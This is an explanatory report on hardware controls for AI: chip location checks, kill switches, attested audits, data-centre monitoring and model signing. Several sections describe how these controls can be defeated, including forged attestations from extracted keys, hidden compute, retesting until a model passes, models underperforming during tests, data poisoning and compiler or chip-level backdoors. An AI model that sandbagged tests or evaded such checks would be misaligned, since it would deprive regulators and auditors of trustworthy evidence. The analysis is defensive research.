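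1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52%

and the rack contains many other parts that can fail. Operators could include spare GPUs and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where each chip connects to its neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes between others.

Erasing keys isn't enough to enforce rules about future use, because the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. The enclosure would have to destroy the chip first. Petrie and Aarne suggest methods such as a burst of high voltage or a small charge of nanothermite, which burns at very high temperatures. A false alarm would ruin a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

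Evidence about past use needs less protection. A tamper-evident case is enough if inspectors visit and the owner wants to avoid being caught. Seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use might work, because an owner who could defeat one seal would still have trouble defeating thousands unnoticed.

### Location checks in late 2026

The rule closest to adoption concerns a chip's location. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and by one estimate smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET assessed five ways to locate chips, and only physical inspections and "ping" checks met its standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. In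 more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, although Feldgoise said pings also have serious limitations.

In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its own key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time t means the chip is within a distance

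d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The check does depend on the key staying in the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer near the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

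Nvidia announced its own location software, later called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The company stressed that the software had no "kill switch", according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. Use was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

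The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, and would make chipmakers report suspected smuggling. Besides pings, the draft accepts inspections of facilities or statements from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement is much weaker evidence than a signed ping, so the act's effect would depend heavily on which methods the department allows.

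The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The compulsory use of Fleet Intelligence weakens the association's objection, at least for software that estimates which country a chip is in.

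Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the leaders of both houses and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland also reports that a Commerce Department rule issued in November begins to block Chinese companies from using large clusters of chips abroad. That rule matters because location checks can't detect this kind of use. Hoefer (2025) points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that an intermediary with ties to China may be using a chip that is in Singapore, where it should be.

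The Chip Security Act would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would be close to the licensing scheme described above.

### Who should be able to stop a chip?

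AI chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that people can't copy, and a few companies make nearly all of them. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them need not affect ordinary computers. Reliable checks on these chips could also let governments allow more exports, because they would have less reason to ban sales to a whole country for fear of smuggling. Rival states could use the checks to show each other, without opening their laboratories, that they were keeping an agreement.

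Critics object that a system for stopping chips is itself a target. Hoefer warns that tracking features would expose chips to manipulation and attack, and the danger is greater if the hardware can also refuse to work. Someone who stole the key that signs firmware updates could shut down thousands of data centres at once. With offline licences, an attacker or a government in a trade dispute could shut them down more slowly by blocking renewals. This would also affect hospitals and power companies that rely on AI.

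O'Gara and colleagues favour research on these controls but acknowledge that careless designs could help governments monitor citizens and suppress legitimate activity, and could expose companies' trade secrets. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors.

Under these controls, a company may buy, house and power a machine yet need permission from a foreign manufacturer or government to keep using it. Whoever grants that permission gains power over every company and country that depends on the chips. A government might introduce licensing to prevent dangerous training runs and later use it against a political opponent or a competitor of a favoured company.

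Petrie and Aarne try to answer these objections in the design. They would publish the guarantee processor's plans, so that outsiders could look for backdoors and compare the plans with scans of randomly chosen chips. This is practical for a small, simple processor but not for a whole GPU, whose design its maker wants to keep secret. A state might still doubt that the chips it didn't scan match the ones it did.

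Each device would accept an update only if k out of n named parties had signed it, so that no party could change the rules alone. With k = 3 and n = 5, no two parties could tighten or loosen a rule. A second signer might also have caught the driver that switched off Nvidia's mining limiter. But any three of the five could block an update, even an urgent security fix, by refusing to sign. The arrangement also gives little protection to a country that isn't among the five, or to the chip's owner if the signers agree with one another.

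The remaining option is for the chip to report a job that breaks a rule without refusing it. The guarantee processor could keep its logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and release them only after an incident or a fixed delay. An attacker would have no shut-off to exploit, and the owner could keep using the chip during a dispute. An early draft of the Chip Security Act took a similar approach, barring features that could disable a chip without due process and leaving the question of slowing chips down to a later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Reporting works best in a regulator's own country, where the regulator can fine the company. A smuggled chip in China would keep working after the report arrived.

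## Can hardware evidence make audits harder to fake?

An outside auditor who tests an AI model through the developer's ordinary service has to send the developer the test questions. The developer may then train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes those models' scores less meaningful. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. The auditor could keep the questions private by running the model on its own computers, but it would need a copy of the weights, which developers rarely hand over. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy and that current methods protect the auditor's especially poorly.

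The auditor also can't tell whether customers get the model that passed. A developer could submit a cautious version and serve a less cautious one, or install the wrong file by mistake. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that behavioural tests, such as asking the served model more questions, cannot verify which saved version of a model is running.

### One audit from start to finish

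*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that addresses both problems. A developer provides a model, and an auditor provides a test made up of questions and the code that scores the answers. A TEE starts from a public software image. As in key release, the developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation and then encrypt their material so that only this TEE can read it.

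The TEE hashes the model and the test. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the software, and produces one overall score, R. In outline, it then signs

A₁ = Sign(a, b ∥ H(M) ∥ H(T) ∥ R)

where a is the attestation key and b is the measurement of the TEE's own software. The TEE publishes this statement in a public log and shuts down. The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights.

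To serve the model, the developer starts a second TEE, which downloads A₁ and includes it in its own attestation. It hashes the weights that the developer loads and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in A₁. For each prompt p and answer x, it signs

A₂ = Sign(a′, b′ ∥ H(M) ∥ p ∥ x ∥ R)

where a′ and b′ are the second TEE's key and measurement. A user who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator which model produced it and how that model scored.

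In the earlier two-weight toy model, the file 12 has a hash beginning 6b51d431. If the auditor tests that file and the developer later loads the file 13, the serving TEE calculates a hash beginning 3fdba35f and stops. The developer could delete the comparison from the serving program, but that would change b′, and users' software should then reject the machine. The developer could also run the second model on an ordinary server, but that server can't produce a valid A₂. In both cases, users' software detects the swap only if it requires the right signature.

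### Why a changed copy needs new evidence

Developers often quantise a model before serving it, which changes its hash, so A₁ does not apply to the quantised copy. They can have that copy tested too, or have a TEE quantise the model and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the quantised copy came from the original.

Schnabl and colleagues use such a proof to let a test of the small copy stand in for a test of the full model, because their hardware had little memory. This is the weakest step in their design, since the signature shows where the copy came from but not that it behaves like the original. In their tests, the 4-bit copy answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while a 16-bit version answered 58.9 per cent, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The copies gave 12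 and 13 toxic answers out of 500, but a sample of that size could only reveal a large difference. In a test for dangerous abilities, the weaker copy might pass when the full model would fail, so it is safer to test the version that customers will use.

Fine-tuning is a stronger reason for a new test because it can remove a model's safeguards. Evidence that a copy descends from a safe model therefore gives little assurance that the copy is safe. A developer that updates its model every month would need a new audit every month, so the cost of each audit matters.

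### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves ("enclave" is another word for a TEE), which have no GPU. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three tests covering summarising, general knowledge and toxic answers.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
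| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, no enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU. By its own prices, however, that is the ratio for four cores without an enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is

5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU. Protected mode slowed an H100 by only a few per cent in the ETH Zurich tests, so an audit on current hardware should have far less overhead than the prototype suggests. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

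### A test of Gemini with secret questions

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in Google's cloud on an H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. Two organisations evaluated it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. These came from the reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

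The software, PySyft, comes from OpenMined, another non-profit. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old open-source model, in place of Anthropic's own, and the test had five questions, so neither side risked exposing anything secret. NIST also plans to use PySyft in a collaboration meant to inform voluntary standards.

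In an audit like this, the developer's code for running the model and the auditor's scoring code may each be secret, but neither side wants to allow a program that could send its data out of the TEE. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, and none that can use the network. Both sides must approve the code before it runs.

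With Gemini this worked only in part. The model relied on Google's proprietary functions, which the team judged too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not check all the code. The TEE's operating system also has no reproducible builds, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore owned the servers and vouched for the evidence in a test of its own model.

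Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. This claim is too strong, because the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks broke TDX with cheap devices on the memory wiring. The pilot protects well against questions leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a developer determined to read them. Even so, Google would have had to attack its own servers to obtain some test questions.

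The pilot also had no equivalent of A₂, so Gemini's customers can't check that their answers come from the weights AVERI tested. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two of the main services for renting access to models, offers attested answers through its API. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI companies' lack of infrastructure for managing keys at commercial scale. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is an exception, but Apple does not link its measurements to an outside audit of the model.

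### Evidence about training as well as testing

A test score gives no information about how a developer made the model. A hospital might want proof that the training data had gone through a program that removes patients' names, and a regulator might want proof that a particular dataset went into the model. *PAL*M*, the research system that checks a GPU's token before using it, extends signed evidence to these earlier stages. It covers

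- preparing a dataset and calculating statistics about it, such as how often each word appears
- training a model, and later fine-tuning, quantising or pruning it
- running a test and recording the score
- answering a single question or holding a whole conversation.

The TEE hashes the inputs and outputs of each stage, then signs the hashes together with the name of the operation and the GPU's attestation. For a test, the inputs are the model, the test questions and the tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens). A verifier can link the stages because the output of one has the same hash as the input of the next. The verifier could trace an answer back through quantisation and training to a dataset without seeing the dataset, but would need someone it trusts to identify which dataset has that hash.

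Large datasets are awkward because they don't fit in the TEE's memory, and the operator could change a file on disk after the TEE had hashed it. *PAL*M* therefore hashes each record as the TEE reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, though, and an ordinary chain of hashes gives a different result for each order. The system avoids this by multiplying:

D = h(d₁ ∥ 1) × h(d₂ ∥ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∥ n) mod q

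Here dᵢ is the record in position i, h turns it into a number, and "mod q" means the remainder after division by a large prime, q. Suppose q is 11 and three records give 3, 5 and 7. The TEE can read them in any order and get a product of 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. If the operator replaces the second record with one that gives 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. Including each record's position in its hash lets the check detect correct records supplied out of position.

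The researchers tested the system with Intel TDX and one H100. They report an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations, but this is a share of the total time, which includes the overhead. The table uses the more usual method, which compares the extra time with the time the same protected machine takes without the measurements.

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
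|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics on a collection of books | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preparing 1 per cent of that collection | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | 2.6% | 13% |

Hashing a record from disk took about 2.5 milliseconds, regardless of the operation. That is substantial next to the roughly 4 milliseconds it takes to count the record's words, but small next to the 311 milliseconds it takes to fine-tune Llama on it. A developer also has to measure a dataset's statistics only once and can then reuse the evidence.

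Hashing the weights also adds a fixed delay. It took about 27 seconds for Llama's 15 gigabytes, which nearly tripled the time for a single question but added only 13 per cent to a session of 50 questions. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would take about half an hour. A company could accept that delay if the server hashed the weights once, when it loaded them, and then ran for weeks.

The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker could defeat it, and found that its guarantees held. That result assumes the chips work as their makers intend, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are open to a developer who owns the machine. The experiments used one GPU and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Later research would need to address evidence for training runs spread over thousands of GPUs.

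### From one machine to a whole data centre

An agreement between governments to limit AI development would need evidence about everything a data centre does. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines whether TEEs could supply it. Gloria Z wrote the paper during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to restrict AI development. The paper does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

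Its optimistic starting point is that Apple, Google and Meta already build attested AI services because customers want privacy. An inspector could request the same attestation that a customer's phone requests. If the attested software contained safety filters and kept a log of its work, the inspector could confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that every request to that software went through the filters. Governments could then build on systems that companies already have a commercial reason to maintain.

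The trouble is that an attestation covers one virtual machine. The operator can start a second one on the same hardware, with a different model and no filters, and the first can't detect it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that hides 1 per cent of its work. The hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and would take

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

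to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Every attestation the inspector received in that time could be genuine.

An attestation can also miss part of a machine it covers. The measurements have to include every setting that affects the model's behaviour, and a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's design found vulnerabilities caused by gaps of this kind. An operator might turn off a filter in approved software by changing a setting that isn't measured. Model hashes can have gaps too, especially if a developer tries to hide the model's structure. For example, if a hashing scheme ignored the order of the weights, a model with weights 1 and 2 would have the same hash as one with weights 2 and 1.

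Gloria Z thinks many of the problems have known solutions that need money and effort. Companies would have to offer reproducible builds. Chipmakers would have to publish the designs of security-critical parts, as the OpenTitan project does, and sometimes give up speed for security. Researchers would need years to find and fix the remaining flaws.

Two problems have no settled solution. The first is that chipmakers control the keys, and anybody who can certify a key can produce valid reports for a chip that doesn't exist. Requiring keys from several companies would spread the trust among them, and PUFs might tie identities more closely to the chips. The second problem is finding unreported work. Inspectors could compare the logs with the data centre's power use and network traffic, and repeat randomly chosen jobs. They could also have a GPU do a quick calculation with the weights that should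 be in its memory, with a deadline too short for it to load them from elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that these checks together could detect unreported work that makes up only 1 per cent of the total.

Commercial demand is likely to help more with the known problems than with these two. Gloria Z acknowledges that a company gains little by making a private chatbot secure against a state. The chatbot's users also have little reason to pay for proof of what the rest of the data centre is doing.

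### How a genuine audit can mislead

A test can produce a valid signature even if it is weak. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on how hard it is to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Keeping the questions secret adds to the problem because the public can't judge them. The hash H(T) shows that two models took the same test, but not whether the test was difficult or relevant. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so at least one party besides the auditor sees it.

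A developer can also take the test many times. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best result. Suppose each of 27 unsafe versions has a 5 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

and the developer could then serve that version with a valid certificate. To prevent this, the auditor would have to register every attempt before it starts and publish the failures too.

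The model itself may behave differently during a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform. Matching hashes don't help with this problem, because the same weights can behave well in the test and badly in service. An auditor could make the test harder to recognise by using questions like those customers ask and sending them through the program that serves customers.

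Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own weights or test software, the hash from the trusted execution environment (TEE) would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A hash taken only at launch would not change, so the TEE would have to keep measuring the software and the weights while the test ran.

All of this assumes that the hardware's keys stay secret. A developer with a key extracted from one processor could sign A₁ with any score without running the test, or sign A₂ for answers from a different model. The auditor can reduce the first risk by choosing the test machine and keeping it under guard, but the machines that serve customers usually belong to the developer or its cloud company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on TEEs from different makers. A forger would then have to break all of them to deceive a verifier who required every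 signature, but breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

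## Which attacks do secure development, hardware checks and audits each catch?

A signed test result identifies the model that was tested, but somebody may have corrupted that model before the test. If so, the hardware will still encrypt it, check it and sign evidence about it, just as it would for a sound model. Developers also need earlier defences, which cover the data, code and people involved in building a model, and later ones, which cover how the model behaves.

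Security engineers harden a system by removing its weak points and arranging its defences in layers, so that an attacker who gets past one layer still faces the next. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. The benefit shrinks if the layers share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch both off.

AI hardening has roughly three layers. In secure development, the developer tries to keep bad data, code and people away from the model while building it. Hardware checks are the controls described so far, from secure boot to key release. In an audit, an independent party tests the model or inspects the records of how the developer made it.

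### Five levels of protection against theft

Much of the current guidance builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws largely on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. The RAND report covers theft of the weights but not alteration. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table shows some of the hardware measures that each level adds.

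| Level | Attackers | Hardware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Physical security keys for sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Separate devices for storing weights |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Confidential computing "when available"; limits on how fast data can leave; protected logs |
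| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; mathematical verification of key components |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It offers its recommendations to inform security teams and does not claim they are a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

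They did agree strongly that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also considered SL5 impossible at the time, and recommended developing something like a hardware security module for AI. Gekker and colleagues later described a similar idea, the secure weight module.

Much of the follow-up concerns SL5. Nevo, the report's lead author, proposed a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, working on a technical plan and a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of the standard in May as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*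 (2026), published in August, presents a design for buildings that only run finished models. The design uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and RAND intends it to protect weights from alteration as well as theft.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. The programme of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for AI data centres. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, for public comment. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do too little to protect their integrity, a gap directly relevant to tampering.

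### Hardware in RAND's life-cycle guide

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of systems and attacks. This voluntary guide divides an AI system's life into four stages (design, develop, deploy and operate). For each stage, it lists baseline controls, which RAND says every system must have, followed by more specific ones.

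At the design stage, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* asks developers to buy from vetted data vendors, take software packages only from secure repositories, and guard the machines. It also asks them to "create a secure enclave for data during processing". This makes confidential computing a baseline control, whereas the 2024 report introduced it only at the fourth of five levels. The entry is one line long and attributes the enclave to cryptographic keys, although a processor has to provide the isolation. It doesn't specify which hardware developers should use or what evidence they should demand.

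During development, the main task is to protect the training environment and the tests. An overview table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists attestation under "secure deployment processes" from this stage onwards. This is weak support for using hardware checks during development, because software engineers also use "attestation" to mean a signed statement about how they built a program.

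The deployment page of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six priority controls for weights, and the last is hardware-based encryption of stored weights. This encryption would stop a thief who takes a disk, but not one who reads the memory of a running server. RAND links all six to theft or unauthorised access. Only RAND's full list of 19 controls includes checking the weights with hashes and signatures, so a developer who used only the priority controls could fail to detect altered weights.

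The introduction to RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* names confidential computing as a key control for the operating stage, but the tables that follow contain no instruction to use it.

### Four approaches to integrity

Alteration is the main subject of Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. A subverted coding model might add security holes only when it recognises an American government project, for example. They propose four kinds of defence:

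- securing the infrastructure, so that nobody can change the weights, the training data or the programs that filter the data
- auditing the data for poison and recording where they came from
- auditing the finished model, through its behaviour and its internal workings
- AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may be compromised.

Aarne also co-wrote the proposal for guarantee processors on AI chips, but hardware checks play only a small part here. The two researchers recommend periodically checking the models that serve customers against reference hashes, "ideally" through a hardware-enforced channel. None of their four approaches depends on such a channel.

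A hash comparison works much less well during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed reference. The developer could save everything at each step for a later audit, but if a model's weights fill 1 terabyte and training takes 100,000 steps, the weights alone would need 100,000 terabytes of storage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training that gives exactly the same result when repeated, so that an auditor could rerun parts of it.

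### The signature between the build and the device

Once training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer can sign them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe a common format for these signatures in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, released in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokeniser. The signing program hashes each file *f* and makes a list, or manifest:

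M = (name₁, H(f₁)), (name₂, H(f₂)), …, (nameₙ, H(fₙ))

It then signs the whole list with the developer's private key k:

σ = Sign(k, M)

The signature σ goes into a separate file, so the format works for any kind of model. To verify the model, a device checks σ with the developer's public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. An attacker can't combine new weights with an old settings file, because the signature covers them together.

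An attacker who steals the signing key k can sign anything, so the signing format supports keys that stay inside a hardware security module. It also supports short-lived certificates that tie each signature to the signer's identity.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the developer signed only at publication, an insider could alter the weights after training, and the developer would sign the altered version. The user should verify the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory.

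Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. This shows that signing is practical for a large publisher, but it doesn't show how many customers check the signatures.

On an ordinary server, the operator can also delete the signature check. Hardware can protect against this if the developer encrypts the weights, builds the check into the program that loads the model, and releases the decryption key only to a machine that attests to running that program. The signature then identifies the model the developer approved, and the attestation shows that the program will load only that model. The OMS format doesn't require any of this, and CoSAI leaves combining model signing with confidential computing to future work.

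The loading program should require a particular hash as well as a valid signature. Otherwise the operator could load an older model from the same developer, perhaps one with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

CoSAI also warns that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer's signed claim about a test score may be false, since the signature shows only who made the claim. An attested test result is stronger evidence because the hardware identifies the program that calculated the score.

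### Eight attacks

The table shows which of eight attacks each of the three layers should catch. The entries are inferred from how each layer works, because no single experiment has compared the layers.

| Attack | Secure development | Hardware checks | Audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Partly prevents | Miss | Sometimes detects | Filters remove much of the poison, but whatever model results becomes the approved one. |
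| Malicious software dependency | Partly prevents | Miss if it is in the approved build | Sometimes detects | Vetting can exclude a bad package, but after approval its hash is the expected hash. |
| Weights altered in storage | Partly prevents | Detect, and can prevent loading | Misses if it came earlier | The altered file no longer matches the signed hash. |
| Backdoor added by a compiler | Sometimes detects | Miss if it is in the approved build | Usually misses | The original weights are clean, and the developer approves the compiled program without knowing what it contains. |
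| Backdoor split between model and chip | Usually misses | Miss | Usually misses | The model behaves properly by itself, and the attacker made the chip that would have to check it. |
| Another model substituted by the operator | Misses | Detect, and can prevent loading | Sometimes detects | The developer's work is over by then, so the evidence has to come from the serving machine. |
| Safety filter removed | Partly prevents | Detect if the measurement includes it | Sometimes detects | An attestation covers only the programs and settings that somebody chose to measure. |
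| Weights copied by an insider | Partly prevents | Partly prevent | Sometimes detects afterwards | Hardware can withhold keys from staff, but not from software that the insider can approve. |

### When the corruption comes before the signature

Hardware checks miss poisoned data, a malicious dependency that was approved, and a backdoor in an approved compiler, because the hardware protects whatever the developer gives it, including a model that is already corrupt.

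Data poisoning is the clearest example of an attack that hardware checks miss. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, users could then get past the model's safeguards. No hardware check on DeepSeek's servers would have helped, because the poisoned weights were the ones that DeepSeek meant to release.

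Filtering the data helps, but the filter has to be extraordinarily good. Banerjee and Aarne start from an experiment in which 250 documents, averaging 1,150 tokens each, were enough to plant a backdoor. The number hardly depended on the size of the model. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of the poison, the attacker needs a thousand times as much:

250 × 1,150 × 1,000 ≈ 288 million tokens

These 250,000 documents would make up only 0.0003 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. That is a lot for one person to write, but a program could easily generate them. But the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the calculation assumes that the result holds for one with 5 trillion. A stricter filter would also discard more good data, which makes the model worse.

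An auditor who tests only the model's behaviour may never come across the trigger, which could be one of 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible strings of ten letters. Examining the weights directly can work better, though it is difficult when there are hundreds of billions of them.

When a customer receives encrypted weights under a key-release scheme, the hardware that protects the weights from theft also prevents the customer from examining them for a backdoor. The developer or an auditor with access therefore has to examine them before the model ships.

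A malicious software package can enter the build in the same way. The best-known example from ordinary software is the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders inserted malicious code during the company's build. The company's own process then signed the altered product, though CoSAI cites the case as a leak of signing keys. Thousands of customers installed the product with a valid signature. A signed AI server image could carry a malicious package just as easily.

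The compiler is a less obvious target for attackers. It turns a model into a program that runs efficiently on a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor at this step, so that the compiled program changes its answer when the input contains a trigger. Inspecting the training data or the original weights can't reveal the backdoor, because the compiler adds it later. The researchers concluded that people can reliably detect such backdoors only at the stage where an attacker inserts them, and that developers need to know the origin of every part of the process, including the compiler.

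A developer could compile the model on two separately installed machines and compare the files. If the process is reproducible, this would expose a compiler that had been tampered with on one machine, but not a backdoor in the version that everybody downloads. Hardware attestation would help if the operator later recompiled the model with a different compiler, since the program's hash would change, but not if the developer had approved the bad version.

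### A backdoor with half its logic in the chip

*HAMLOCK* describes an attack that splits a backdoor between the model and the chip it runs on. The attacker changes the model's weights so that up to three neurons give unusually high values when an image contains a trigger, such as a small red square. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly. But a tiny circuit in the chip monitors those neurons, and when the high values appear, a second circuit changes the final scores so that the wrong class gets the highest one.

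The first circuit can be tiny because the model does the harder job of recognising the trigger. Suppose a neuron normally stays below 8 and jumps to 1,000 when the trigger appears. A computer stores 1,000 as roughly 1.95 × 2⁹, so the circuit only has to detect an exponent of 9 where it is normally no more than 2. The researchers estimate that this adds as little as 0.01 per cent to the chip's area and power use.

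The attack succeeded every time on three sets of small images and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers also report that it got past current methods for finding backdoors in models, because the model by itself never misclassifies the trigger.

In one version of the attack, a company trains a clean model and sends it to a chip maker, who alters the weights before installing them. The altered weights would no longer match the company's hash, but the researchers consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from the finished device. Attestation fails too, because the chip maker built the root of trust and could make the chip report the original hash.

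Testing the complete device offers the best chance of detection, because the device misclassifies images that contain the trigger. A tester would still have to find the trigger, and the circuit can stay inactive for months or until particular conditions occur. The researchers also argue that measuring the chip's power use or probing its logic would miss the circuit, but they did not run those tests. Their work covers image classifiers on custom chips for small devices. It excludes general-purpose GPUs, so it doesn't show that the attack works on the chips that run large language models.

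### Changes and copies after release

Hardware checks work best against tampering that happens after the developer has approved a sound model. The hash comparison used to link an audit to the served model also catches altered weights and substituted models, but it protects customers only if their software requires evidence of the match.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that at least two people approve each new model before it serves customers, and that somebody independent confirm that the running model is the approved one. This organisational control guards against an insider who replaces both the model and the reference hash.

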